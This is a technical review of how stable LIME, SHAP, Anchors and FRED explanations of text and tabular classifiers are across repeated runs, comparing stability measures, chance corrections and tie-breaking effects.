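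*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) works out how small the noise in two features' weights must be, relative to the gap between them, for their order to stay the same. Let features $i$ and $j$ have average weights $\mu_i>\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ across runs. If

$$\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2\le\eta\,(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 ,$$

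then $i$ outranks $j$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. For average weights of 0.10 and 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.005, this guarantees the order in 87.5% of runs. The guarantee is cautious, since with bell-shaped noise the figure would be 99.8%. To cover a whole top three out of ten features, the paper adds up the permitted errors for all 21 pairs of one selected and one unselected feature. The result assumes that the weights vary independently, which is doubtful for LIME because all the weights in a run come from the same perturbed samples.

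Visani and colleagues measure the stability of LIME's coefficients with a second index, the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI). They calculate a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run. For each variable, they compare every pair of runs that selected it and find the share of pairs whose intervals overlap. CSI is the average of these shares over the variables. They decided against a formal test of whether two coefficients are equal because the penalty in LIME's regression shifts the coefficients by an amount that depends on the sample.

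The CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot. Two intervals of equal width overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the intervals are accurate, about 99.4% of pairs overlap, whether the coefficients typically vary by 1% or by 50%. A low CSI therefore indicates that the coefficients vary more than their standard errors imply. A variable that only two runs selected has just one pair of intervals, but it influences the index as much as a variable that all ten runs selected.

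### Overlap that arises by chance

Two sets can overlap even if the method picks words at random. If each set contains $k$ of a text's $d$ words, each word in the first set has a $k/d$ chance of being in the second, so the sets share $k^2/d$ words on average. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for this chance overlap. It averages 0.20 for random sets of three words out of ten, and 0.67 for random sets of eight.

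Researchers in feature selection, which means choosing the variables to train a model on, had already met this problem. Their runs usually differ in the training data, but the calculation is the same. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts the expected overlap from the observed overlap $r$ and divides by the largest value that the difference can take:

$$I=\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d}.$$

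Identical sets score 1 on Kuncheva's index, and random sets score 0 on average. If two sets of three words share two, and the text has ten words, the index is $(2-0.9)/(3-0.9)\approx 0.52$. In a hundred-word text the same overlap gives 0.66, because it is less likely to arise by chance. In a four-word text it gives −0.33, because any two sets of three words out of four must share at least two. The Jaccard similarity is 0.5 in all three texts. For more than two runs, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs.

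Kuncheva's index requires all the sets to be the same size, and anchors aren't. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, list five properties that a stability measure should have:

- It works for sets of different sizes.
- It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
- It has fixed upper and lower bounds.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and always does so then.
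- It has a constant average for random sets.

None of the 15 published measures that they examined had all five, so they proposed a new one. If $\hat p_f$ is the share of the $M$ runs that selected feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average size of the sets, then

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\bigl(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\bigr)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f).$$

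The numerator measures how inconsistently the runs select each feature, and the denominator is the value expected from random selection. A feature that every run selects, or that no run selects, adds nothing to the numerator. When every run selects the same number of features, the measure equals Kuncheva's index.

For the four runs {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b} and {d, e} in a ten-word text, the selection shares are 0.75 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for each of c, d and e. The numerator is 0.133 and the denominator is 0.16, so the stability is 1 − 0.133/0.16 = 0.17. The same four runs would score 0.32 in a hundred-word text and −0.11 in a text of only these five words.

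Nogueira and colleagues prove that their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, such as doctors classifying patients. Each run corresponds to a rater who sorts the words into selected and unselected. Nogueira and colleagues also adopt a conventional scale for kappa, on which values above 0.75 indicate excellent agreement and values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

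The correction depends on which words count as candidates. It treats every word in the text as equally likely to be picked, including "the" and "of", which a sensible method would rarely select. Suppose a hundred-word review has five decisive words and a method picks one of them at random in each run. Its corrected score is 0.19. A positive score means the runs agree more than they would if words were picked at random from the whole text, but the method may be choosing at random among the words that matter.

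### The random baselines in the SHAP study

Hwang and colleagues use a different kind of random baseline for each type of measure. For Euclidean distance, they imagine a fixed total of 0.4 that a random process divides among the features. On average, the leading third of the features receives a share $\rho$ of this total. The process is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random proportions, and its parameter $\kappa$ sets how closely the divisions cluster around their average. With $T$ for the total and $r$ for the number of leading features, the typical distance between two independent divisions is

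$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{\kappa+1}} ,$$

where $c$ is the sum of the squares of the features' average shares. The average share is $\rho/r$ for each leading feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for each of the others.

Hwang and colleagues vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. For ten features, this gives distances from 0.125 to 0.214, and they use the lowest, 0.125, as the threshold.

In the results they show, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every model and dataset. They warn that this doesn't establish that the explanations are stable. Some inputs may have been unable to cross the threshold, because it is a fixed total of 0.4, however small the SHAP values are. If the absolute SHAP values sum to 0.06 in each run, the distance between the runs can't exceed 0.12.

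For rankings, they use a Mallows model, which randomly shuffles a shared central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^n$, where $n$ is the number of feature pairs ordered differently from the central ranking. A $q$ of 0 would always return the central ranking, and as $q$ approaches 1, all rankings become equally likely. They set $q$ to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, simulate 20,000 pairs of rankings for each, and use the lowest of the three average distances as the threshold.

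For the top three features, the Mallows model with $q=0.3$ implies an average Jaccard distance of about 0.30. The possible distances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so a pair of rankings exceeds this threshold whenever their top threes differ by even one feature. Two rankings drawn from the Mallows model differ in this way about 57% of the time. If 40% of observed pairs exceed the threshold, they therefore disagree less often than the Mallows model predicts. The threshold is more informative for rank-biased overlap, which can take many more values.

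The Mallows baseline also differs from pure chance. Two top-three sets drawn at random from eight features have an average Jaccard distance of 0.74, far above the baseline's 0.30. Hwang and colleagues chose values around $q=0.4$ because they roughly matched the variability they observed, so the baseline partly reflects the data it is compared with. They call it a yardstick and say that exceeding it doesn't guarantee statistical significance or practical harm.

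### Unequal lengths, empty sets and near-synonyms

When two anchors have different lengths, their Jaccard similarity cannot reach 1. "Not" with "bad" has a similarity of 0.67 with "not", "bad" and "fine", the highest possible score for a set of two words and a set of three. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, recommend using the square root of the product of the two sizes as the maximum overlap. With this maximum and the correction for chance in a ten-word text, the two anchors score 0.76. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set would instead count them as identical.

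Empty anchors need an explicit rule, because the Jaccard similarity of two empty sets is zero divided by zero. The measure of Nogueira and colleagues is also undefined if every run returns an empty set, a case they exclude because feature selection always selects something. Kuncheva suggests a value of 0 for such cases. A method that returned the same empty anchor every time would then be rated no better than random selection. If 87% of runs return an empty anchor and the rest return "great", the average similarity over pairs is 0.77 when two empty sets are treated as identical and 0.02 when their similarity is set to 0. Reporting the share of empty anchors separately avoids hiding this choice in an average.

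Measuring overlap also requires choosing whether to compare words or positions. If a review contains "very" four times, two runs of Anchors may select different occurrences. The anchors then differ by position but look the same as lists of words.

Near-synonyms raise a similar problem. If one run returns "great" and another returns "excellent", the overlap is zero, but a reader would learn much the same from both. Bommert and Rahnenführer encountered this problem in gene data, where many genes carry almost the same information. Their measures count two different features as a match if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Without a further limit, one word in one set could match five in the other. Two of their four new measures therefore allow each feature only one match, while the other two score the matches from each side and keep the lower score. They then subtract the score expected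 by chance, which they estimate by scoring random sets of the same sizes in the same way.

Whether two features are interchangeable depends on what the explanation is for. Income and savings may be closely correlated, but a refused loan applicant would act differently depending on which one the explanation named. Matching individual features also misses cases where whole sets are equivalent. "Not bad" and "very good" tie in the toy sentence even though no word in one pair is a synonym of a word in the other. Bommert and Rahnenführer say that all existing measures count a switch between such sets as instability, and they leave the problem open.

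### How many runs are enough?

A small number of runs can miss an alternative explanation. If a method returns "great" in 80% of runs and "good" in the rest, five runs all return the same word about a third of the time, and the input appears perfectly stable. After five identical runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often other explanations occur is still 45%. Ten identical runs lower that limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

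Five runs give ten pairs, but Hwang and colleagues point out that these pairs are not independent. One unusual run affects four of them. In the "great" and "good" example, the average over the ten pairs has a standard deviation of 0.24, whereas ten independent pairs would give 0.15. The ten pairs are therefore about as informative as four independent ones.

When a study covers many inputs, the simplest remedy is to calculate one average per input and treat each average as one observation, because the runs for one input don't affect those for another. With 200 inputs, five runs each may be enough for a precise overall average, even though the score for any single input is unreliable.

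Nogueira and colleagues provide a confidence interval for a single input's score, based on how much each run contributes to it. Suppose 50 runs on a hundred-word review return "great" 40 times and "good" 10 times. The score is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.80. Their test for whether two methods differ in stability divides the difference in scores by its standard error. The interval relies on a large-sample approximation and fails when all the runs agree, because its width is then zero even with only five runs.

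Bogaert and colleagues calculate an interval for the average correlation. Because correlations can't exceed 1, the researchers first transform them so that their distribution is closer to a bell curve, then convert the interval's limits back. The interval narrows as the number of runs grows. Longer texts make each correlation more precise but don't necessarily narrow the interval, because the explanations may still differ from run to run.

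### The verdict depends on the measure

Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure affects conclusions about LIME. They replaced words in a text with similar ones while keeping the predicted class the same. They stopped and counted the attack on the explanation as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold.

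The experiments used tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29, with one neural network fine-tuned for each dataset. They covered nine measures and four thresholds, with 50 texts for each combination. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks at the strictest and most lenient thresholds. The number after rank-biased overlap is $p$, and lower values give more weight to the top of the list. The weighted versions of the other measures give more influence to words with large LIME weights.

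| Measure | Tweets, below 30% | Tweets, below 60% | Symptoms, below 30% | Symptoms, below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.5 | 12 | 40 | 6 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.7 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| Rank-biased overlap, 0.9 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Jaccard | 2 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Kendall | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kendall, weighted | 52 | 81 | 42 | 84 |
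| Spearman's footrule | 14 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted | 2 | 69 | 4 | 94 |

At the 30% threshold, attacks on LIME appear to fail almost every time when measured by weighted Jaccard, but to succeed almost every time when measured by Kendall. The threshold matters as much as the measure, since the Jaccard success rate on tweets rises from 2% to 100% between the two thresholds. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's measure is too sensitive for this purpose, weighted Jaccard is too coarse, and rank-biased overlap offers a good balance.

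Each measure also guided its own search for replacement words, so the rows describe different altered texts. One example allows a cleaner comparison because all nine measures score the same two explanations, one for a patient's description of heartburn and one for a copy that changes only "a lot" to "a lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity of the explanations was 0.90 by weighted Jaccard, 0.75 by rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule and 0.10 by Kendall.

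The low Kendall scores are probably weak evidence about Kendall's tau as statisticians usually define it. The formula that Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which two lists have different words, whereas the usual tau counts the pairs of words in opposite orders. If a new word enters at the top and pushes all the others down one place, every position differs and the similarity is 0, even though the remaining words are still in the same order.

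These experiments changed the input, so they don't measure run-to-run stability directly. But LIME drew new perturbed samples for each altered text, and Burger and colleagues attribute the high success rate under Kendall to that sampling rather than to the replaced words. They note that LIME's natural variation alone brings similarity close to 70% for some datasets and sampling settings. Rerunning LIME on the unaltered text would show how much of each drop in similarity the new words caused.

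Because there are so many measures, researchers can end up choosing one that favours their method. Nogueira and colleagues cite a warning that this may bias the published literature, and they mention a software package that offers seven stability measures with no guidance on which to use.

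## What have repeated-run comparisons found, and when does a high score mislead?

The most direct comparison of Anchors, LIME and SHAP across repeated runs on text comes from the evaluation of FRED. Lopardo and colleagues measured robustness as the average Jaccard similarity between a reference run and its reruns, using up to 100 texts that a classifier had labelled positive. LIME and SHAP rank every word, so the researchers kept only as many top words as FRED highlighted in the same text, while the length of each Anchors explanation was determined by the Anchors algorithm itself.

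| Classifier and texts | Reruns | Anchors | LIME | SHAP | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Restaurants | 2 | 0.850 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 2 | 0.640 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| Decision tree, Tweets | 10 | 0.650 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Random forest, Tweets | 10 | 0.493 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 2 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.602 |

RoBERTa and DistilBERT are pretrained neural networks, and a random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees. The FRED column is for the version of FRED that masks words instead of replacing them with other words.

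Anchors has the lowest score in the first four rows. The random forest on Tweets gives the clearest comparison because every method highlighted about 11% of the text, or roughly one word in a tweet of nine or ten. LIME highlighted the same word almost every time, while Anchors did so about half the time. The model, the tweets and the length of the explanations were the same, so the difference must come from the methods. Removing the words Anchors chose also lowered the classifier's score less, by 0.28 on average compared with 0.38 for LIME's words. A method that accepts any sufficient word would produce this pattern, although the scores don't show how many words were sufficient.

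Anchors doesn't always score lowest. With a decision tree on Restaurants, it scored 0.968 and LIME 0.822. Perhaps the tree used only one or two words in each review, and LIME had to fill the rest of its quota with words whose weights were pure noise. FRED isn't reliably more robust than the others either. With a logistic classifier on IMDb, it scored 0.595, below Anchors at 0.622 and far below LIME at 0.950.

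Lopardo and colleagues repeat their earlier conclusion that Anchors behaves poorly on confident predictions, but they don't split any of these scores by confidence. The RoBERTa results on Restaurants come largely from confident predictions. When the researchers removed the words FRED selected from these reviews, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 0.548 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The largest standard deviation possible for that average is 0.50, so nearly all the drops must have been close to 0 or close to 1. A drop close to 1 requires an original confidence close to 1, so the model must have been that confident on about half of the reviews or more. But there is no group of uncertain reviews to compare with, so we can't tell whether confidence lowered the Anchors score of 0.850.

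### Why SHAP scored 1.000

Lopardo and colleagues attribute SHAP's stability to an exhaustive search over all subsets of words in short documents. That is feasible for a ten-word tweet, which has 1,024 subsets, but not for the IMDb reviews. With RoBERTa, one version of FRED highlighted 3.8% of each IMDb review on average. Because FRED always highlights at least one word, a typical review must have had at least 26 words, and therefore at least 67 million subsets, too many to test in the 15 seconds SHAP took per review. SHAP was more likely stable because the software worked through groups of words in a fixed order and masked words instead of drawing random background examples. Random backgrounds were a main source of the variation that Hwang and colleagues found in SHAP explanations of tabular data.

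SHAP's perfect repeatability score didn't make its explanations more faithful. On Restaurants, removing the words SHAP highlighted lowered RoBERTa's score by 0.32, while removing those highlighted by Anchors, LIME or FRED lowered it by 0.53 to 0.55. All four methods highlighted about 13% of the text. Anchors had the least repeatable explanations of the four, yet removing its words had more effect than removing SHAP's. This measure favours methods that look for sets of words to remove, as FRED does, and it penalises a word when other words repeat its evidence. That could partly explain SHAP's low average, but Anchors doesn't look for such sets either.

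### How much LIME varies with its sample size

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations of text vary when the model and input stay the same. They tested three neural networks (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three collections of texts of different lengths. For each text, they generated explanations using between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed samples and compared them with an explanation that used the default 5,000.

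| Texts | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D (symptom descriptions) | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDb | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Explanations of the long IMDb reviews varied most. Below 4,000 samples, a slight difference in sample size changed their explanations markedly. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using only 500 samples, because LIME looks much less stable with so few than it does at its default setting.

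They wanted a baseline for attacks that edit the text. In one of their examples, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a description of symptoms moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the predicted disease stayed the same. Some of that movement might have occurred without any edit.

The baseline runs differed in sample size as well as in their random samples, so they don't measure plain reruns. If sampling noise causes the instability, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The difference between an explanation from 1,000 samples and one from 5,000 then has a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the difference between two default runs. The averages in the table therefore probably understate how stable LIME is when only the seed changes. Burger and colleagues leave the source of the instability open, and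 comparing runs that differ only in seed, at each sample size, would be the obvious way to find it.

### A perfect score on a classifier that guesses

In the last row of the FRED table, which covers DistilBERT on IMDb, Anchors returned the same explanation in every run on every review. This consistency is weak evidence of success, because removing the anchor changed the output by only 0.003 and DistilBERT classified only 50.0% of the reviews correctly. Half of the reviews in that dataset are positive, so a model that gave every review the same label would do equally well.

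Lopardo and colleagues used the basic version of DistilBERT without further training. That version was trained to fill in missing words, not to recognise sentiment, so the output layer that produced the labels probably kept its random starting values. The paper's results support this. Lopardo and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different probability of replacing words in FRED, a setting that Anchors doesn't use. The robustness of Anchors was almost the same both times for RoBERTa on IMDb, at 0.640 and 0.642, and was 0.493 both times for the random forest on Tweets. For DistilBERT on Yelp, it was 0.520 in one experiment and 0.865 in the other, and the average time per explanation went from 184 seconds to 1.5. If the program created a new random output layer whenever it loaded DistilBERT, Anchors was explaining a different classifier in each experiment.

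Anchors probably repeated a single word from run to run. It highlighted 3.9% of each IMDb review on average, while FRED, which shows at most ten words, highlighted 39%. These figures fit one word and ten words out of about 26. The reviews were therefore unusually short, since IMDb reviews average 230 words. Lopardo and colleagues had ranked the texts by length and taken the first 100. If the label never changes when words are removed, every word has an estimated precision of exactly 1 in every run. New random samples then make no difference, and the fixed order in which the program examines words determines which one it returns.

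The running times are consistent with this. Anchors took 0.63 seconds per review, while LIME took 11 seconds for its 5,000 samples. At the same speed, Anchors could have drawn only a few hundred samples, so it must have accepted an answer almost immediately.

The other possibility is an empty anchor. Seldon's version of Anchors would always return one for a classifier with a constant label. The FRED experiments used the original program, and the 3.9% average means the scoring can't have counted every anchor as empty. But the paper doesn't define the similarity of two empty sets, and the instructions Lopardo and colleagues published with their code don't explain how the scoring treats empty anchors. Anyone using the 1.000 as evidence would first have to look at the anchors themselves.

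The drop of 0.003 is weaker evidence against Anchors than it seems, because LIME highlighted about 7.5 times as much of each review, and removing those words lowered the output by 0.019. Per word, the two methods' choices had about the same effect. The model's output depended very little on the text, so the experiment serves as an accidental control, in which three of the four methods scored between 0.897 and 1.000 on a classifier that had learned nothing about sentiment.

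The case also shows that the mechanism behind unstable anchors does not always make repeated runs disagree. When a label survives almost any deletion, many words are valid anchors, and the result depends on how the program picks one. If the estimated precisions differ slightly, it picks a different word each time. But if they are exactly equal, it can pick the same arbitrary word every time, so the least informative anchors may get the highest scores.

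### Other ways to get a high score

Breaking ties by a fixed rule raises a robustness score much as fixing the random seed does, but it is harder to notice because changing the seed doesn't remove the effect. In the toy sentence with two tied pairs, Lopardo and colleagues' exhaustive version of Anchors chooses between the pairs at random, which gives an average similarity of 0.5. A program that always chose the first pair in the sentence would score 1, though the other pair would be just as valid. Seldon's code is more like the second program, since it sorts candidates by estimated precision and takes them from the end of the list, with no random choice between equal estimates.

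A fixed tie-breaking rule is reasonable because it spares users from seeing two different explanations of the same decision and lets auditors reproduce the result. However, a robustness score of 1 then reflects the rule and doesn't show how many equally valid explanations exist. That number has to be measured separately, for example by counting the ties or rerunning with random tie-breaking.

In the extreme case, a method that ignores the model and always highlights the first word scores 1 on every text. The corrections for chance overlap described earlier don't lower this score, because they compare the runs with random selection, and always selecting the same word is as far from random as possible. Running the method on a second model with random weights would reveal the problem, since the explanations wouldn't change.

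Long explanations also raise the score, though less than a constant explanation does. If two explanations of a 26-word review each leave out one word, they share at least 24 words and have a similarity of at least 0.92. In a milder case from the FRED experiments, with DistilBERT on Restaurants, FRED highlighted 70% of each review and scored 0.961, although removing all those words lowered the output by only 0.023. Two random sets of seven words out of ten have an average similarity of 0.55, so correcting for chance helps here, unlike with the constant explanation.

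### Language models and edited inputs

Several of these problems may affect a more recent paper, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared explanations of two kinds of language model used as classifiers. The encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, have 110 to 125 million parameters and an output layer that gives a probability for each label. The decoders, versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters, generate text, so the researchers prompted them for a label and recorded the probability of each possible answer.

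The explanation method deletes each word in turn, records how far the probability of the predicted label falls, and returns the word with the largest fall as the explanation. No step is random, and the researchers also made the decoders' answers deterministic and broke ties by taking the leftmost word, so rerunning the method on the same text would return the same word every time. They instead measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the explanation changes after an edit to the text.

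The texts were edited in six ways, including typos, deleted words, shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back, each at three levels of severity. Testing six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets gave 64,800 comparisons.

| Cases | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.470 | 0.125 |
| Only cases where the label stayed the same | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Words deleted | 0.834 | 0.198 |
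| Words shuffled | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

Among the decoders, the flip rate fell from about 0.15 for the smallest models to 0.083 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues recommend large decoders for audits and regulatory compliance, even though an explanation takes about 636 times as much computation as with BERT. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model type from that of size.

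In the second row, Zhang and colleagues control for changed predictions by leaving out cases where an edit changes the label, since the explanation then has good reason to change too. The gap hardly changes, so changed labels don't explain it. They also wanted to rule out that the gap was a side effect of "peaked" confidence, meaning probabilities very close to 1. This control can't rule that out, because a very confident model is especially likely to keep its label.

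Saturated probabilities might have produced ties in the decoders. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves the recorded probability at exactly 1, every word has an importance of zero, and the leftmost word is picked as the most important. After most edits all the words still tie, so the leftmost word is picked again and the explanation counts as stable. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. If a service reports only four decimal places, log-odds of about 10 are enough.

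This remains an open question because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many words tied. Their measurements suggest that ties can't explain all of the decoders' stability. If every text had ended in a complete tie, deleting words would have changed the top word only when the first word was deleted. The edits removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so this would happen in at most about 12% of cases, but the decoders' flip rate for deleted words was 0.198. Ties could still account for many of the stable cases. The decoders also did better when the top five words were compared, with an average similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, against about 0.6 for the encoders. But if the leftmost rule also filled the other four places, complete ties would raise that score too. Reporting the share of texts whose top importance is zero would answer the question, as would repeating the comparison with random tie-breaking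 or with log-odds that aren't computed from a rounded probability.

The paper's formula for a flip compares the position of the top word in the two texts, not the word itself. If the program does the same, deleting a word before the top word counts as a flip even when the top word stays the same. That would help explain why flip rates are so high for deletion and so low for synonym replacement, which keeps words in place. It doesn't explain the low rate for back-translation, which can also move words. If a tie is broken by choosing the leftmost word in the text, the top word would stay in first position after any edit, so no flip would be counted.

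The encoder results are also open to doubt, because RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, even for texts that had lost a fifth of their words. Zhang and colleagues call the combination of constant labels and changing explanations an "inconsistency paradox". A well-trained sentiment classifier would normally change at least a few labels under such edits, but a model with an untrained output layer might give every text the same label, as DistilBERT seems to have done in the FRED experiments. The paper does not report how the researchers trained the encoders or how accurate they were. If RoBERTa's output layer was untrained, its flip rate of 0.465 is weak evidence about how working encoders behave.

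Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 edited cases with BERT. LIME's top word changed in 74% of the cases, compared with 59% for the method that deletes one word at a time. They take this as evidence that the instability comes from the encoder rather than the choice of method. But the additional changes under LIME could equally come from its own sampling.

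## What makes explanations of confident predictions more stable?

Explanations of a confident prediction can vary because of sampling noise, a lenient acceptance test or redundant evidence in the text, and a remedy for one often doesn't reduce the others. For example, drawing more samples reduces noise but can't break a tie between words that the method scores equally.

### Stricter tests for anchors

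In the twelve-word text at $t=0.5$, all twelve words tie as anchors, although the classifier ignores seven of them. Choosing the most precise anchor, which the default code doesn't do, eliminates those seven. Lowering the tolerance ε from 0.05 to 0.01 also eliminates them, because their precision of 0.97 is below the new threshold of 0.99. Either change leaves five candidates and raises the expected overlap between two runs from 0.08 to 0.20.

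Both changes need more samples. To be 95% confident that a precision exceeds 0.95, Anchors needs at least 59 samples, even if all of them keep the label. For a threshold of 0.99, it needs at least 299. Choosing the most precise set takes a similar number. With 100 samples per word, in about a quarter of runs at least one of the seven ignored words keeps the label in every sample, so it looks as good as the weight-5 word. With 300 samples per word, this happens in about one run in 2,000.

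A lower tolerance can also increase the number of tied anchors. For example, the text with ten equally important words might have a classifier that needs any five of them. At a tolerance of 0.05, any four words pass, which gives 210 anchors. At 0.01, four words fail because their precision is 0.984, so the anchors are the 252 sets of five words.

Another option is to remove more words. If each unprotected word disappears with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the precision of the empty set falls from 0.97 to 0.67. The precision of the seven ignored words falls with it, so they now fail the test by a wide margin. The gap between them and the weighted words grows from 0.03 to 0.33. This is wider than the search's margin of 0.1, so the search is also much less likely to discard a useful word by chance. But the same five words remain tied, because each guarantees the label whatever else disappears.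 The perturbed samples are also further from the original, since a hundred-word review keeps only about twenty words.

Separating the five words requires a further criterion, such as the average score of the perturbed samples. That average is 0.858 when the samples keep the weight-5 word and 0.842 when they keep the weight-4 word. Recording the scores takes almost no extra computation if the classifier provides them. Because the difference is small, noise would give the weight-4 word the higher average about 6% of the time with 100 samples per word, but almost never with 1,000. The anchor would then be stable, but a reader still wouldn't learn that any of the other four words would have been enough.

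### Requiring a drop in the score

FRED uses scores from the start, since it looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average score by at least 15%. For a set of words $c$, the drop is the average score over all perturbed samples minus the average over those in which every word of $c$ is missing:

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid c\notin x].$$

In the twelve-word text at $t=0.5$, the average score is 0.778. Removing the weight-5 word lowers it by 10%, so no single word passes. Four pairs do:

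| Weights of the removed words | Drop in the average score |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 20.5% |
| 5 and 3 | 17.9% |
| 4 and 3 | 15.5% |
| 5 and 2 | 15.3% |

FRED's formal rule minimises only the length, so it doesn't choose among these pairs. But its algorithm records the largest drop found so far. If it compares all the pairs before stopping, it returns the words with weights 5 and 4.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is the right behaviour for a linear classifier when $f$ is the raw score. With a removal probability of 1/2, the drop is half the total contribution of the removed words. The best set of any given length therefore consists of the words with the largest contributions, and FRED never includes a word that counts against the label.

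The number of samples comes from a different argument. FRED considers sets of up to $\ell_{\max}=10$ words, and it draws

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log\bigl(1-2^{-\ell_{\max}}\bigr)}\right\rceil$$

samples, or about 3,000 for $\alpha=0.95$. This gives any particular set of ten words a 95% chance of being absent from at least one sample. That is a weak requirement. A single word is missing from about 1,500 samples, which is plenty for a good average, but a set of ten words is missing from only three on average.

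High confidence makes such long sets more likely. In the forty-word text from earlier, each word contributes 0.2 and the confidence is 0.999. Removing ten words lowers the average score by only about 8%, so no permitted set passes. FRED then returns the set with the largest estimated drop. The text has about 850 million sets of ten words, all equally good, so noise would determine which one FRED returns.

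Redundant evidence can leave FRED with a larger tie than Anchors. In the toy sentence about very good food and service that is not bad, removing any one of "not", "bad", "very" and "good" lowers the average score by 43%. FRED therefore has four tied one-word explanations, with an expected overlap of 0.25, while Anchors has two tied pairs, with an expected overlap of 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues show that when a classifier requires every word on a list, FRED picks the one that occurs least often, but they assume that no two of these words occur equally often, which excludes the tie. These weaknesses are consistent with FRED's uneven robustness scores. With RoBERTa, FRED was slower than Anchors on restaurant reviews (36 seconds per review compared with 15) and faster on IMDb reviews (48 seconds compared with 56).

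### Guaranteeing a level of confidence

Chagas and colleagues enforce a minimum confidence by fixing a set of features, letting all the others vary freely, and computing the classifier's possible raw score closest to the decision boundary. They accept the set only if this worst-case score stays beyond a level that the user chooses.

Their program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, a solver computes the new worst case, and the program puts the feature back if that worst case is too weak. The search uses no random samples and allows no exceptions, so it eliminates both sampling noise and the lenient threshold.

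Its effect on redundant evidence is less regular. The twelve-word text at $t=0.5$ has log-odds of 2.9. The table shows the shortest explanations that guarantee a given share of this value even in the worst case, when all the words outside the explanation are removed.

| Required share of the log-odds | Minimum confidence | Shortest explanations, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | above 0.50 | {5}, {4}, {3}, {2}, {1} |
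| 25% | 0.67 | {5} |
| 50% | 0.81 | {5, 4}, {5, 3} |
| 75% | 0.90 | {5, 4, 3} |

A modest confidence requirement leaves a unique explanation, a stricter requirement brings back a tie, and an even stricter one removes the tie again. Requiring more confidence therefore doesn't always reduce the number of alternative explanations.

The program's explanation also depends on the order in which it tries to drop features, because it stops when it can't drop any more rather than searching for the shortest explanation. At the 25% level, trying the lightest words first gives {5}, while trying the heaviest first gives {3, 2}. A fixed order makes every run agree, but it hides the alternatives, as a fixed tie-breaking rule does.

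Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, using 100 inputs from each class of four tabular datasets. For positive predictions on Spambase, which has 57 features, the average confidence was 0.92, but ordinary sufficient sets guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52. Requiring 75% of the original score raised the guarantee to 0.89 and the average length from 13.3 features to 19.1. The researchers call such increases modest relative to the total number of features, which is fair for Spambase, but the average explanation for positive predictions on the Mushroom dataset grew from 3.3 features to 8.0.

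A better guarantee doesn't always require a longer explanation. When asked only for some improvement, the program found one at the same length for between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class. The guarantee is therefore a natural way to choose between explanations of equal length. The main obstacle is that the solver needs a logical description of every tree, so the method can't explain a classifier that one can only query. The experiments also don't cover text.

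*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* does cover text. The user assigns each word a penalty, and the method returns the guaranteed set of words with the lowest total penalty. Unequal penalties can break ties between sets of the same length. In the twelve-word text, giving heavier words slightly lower penalties would make the method select the weight-5 word every time.

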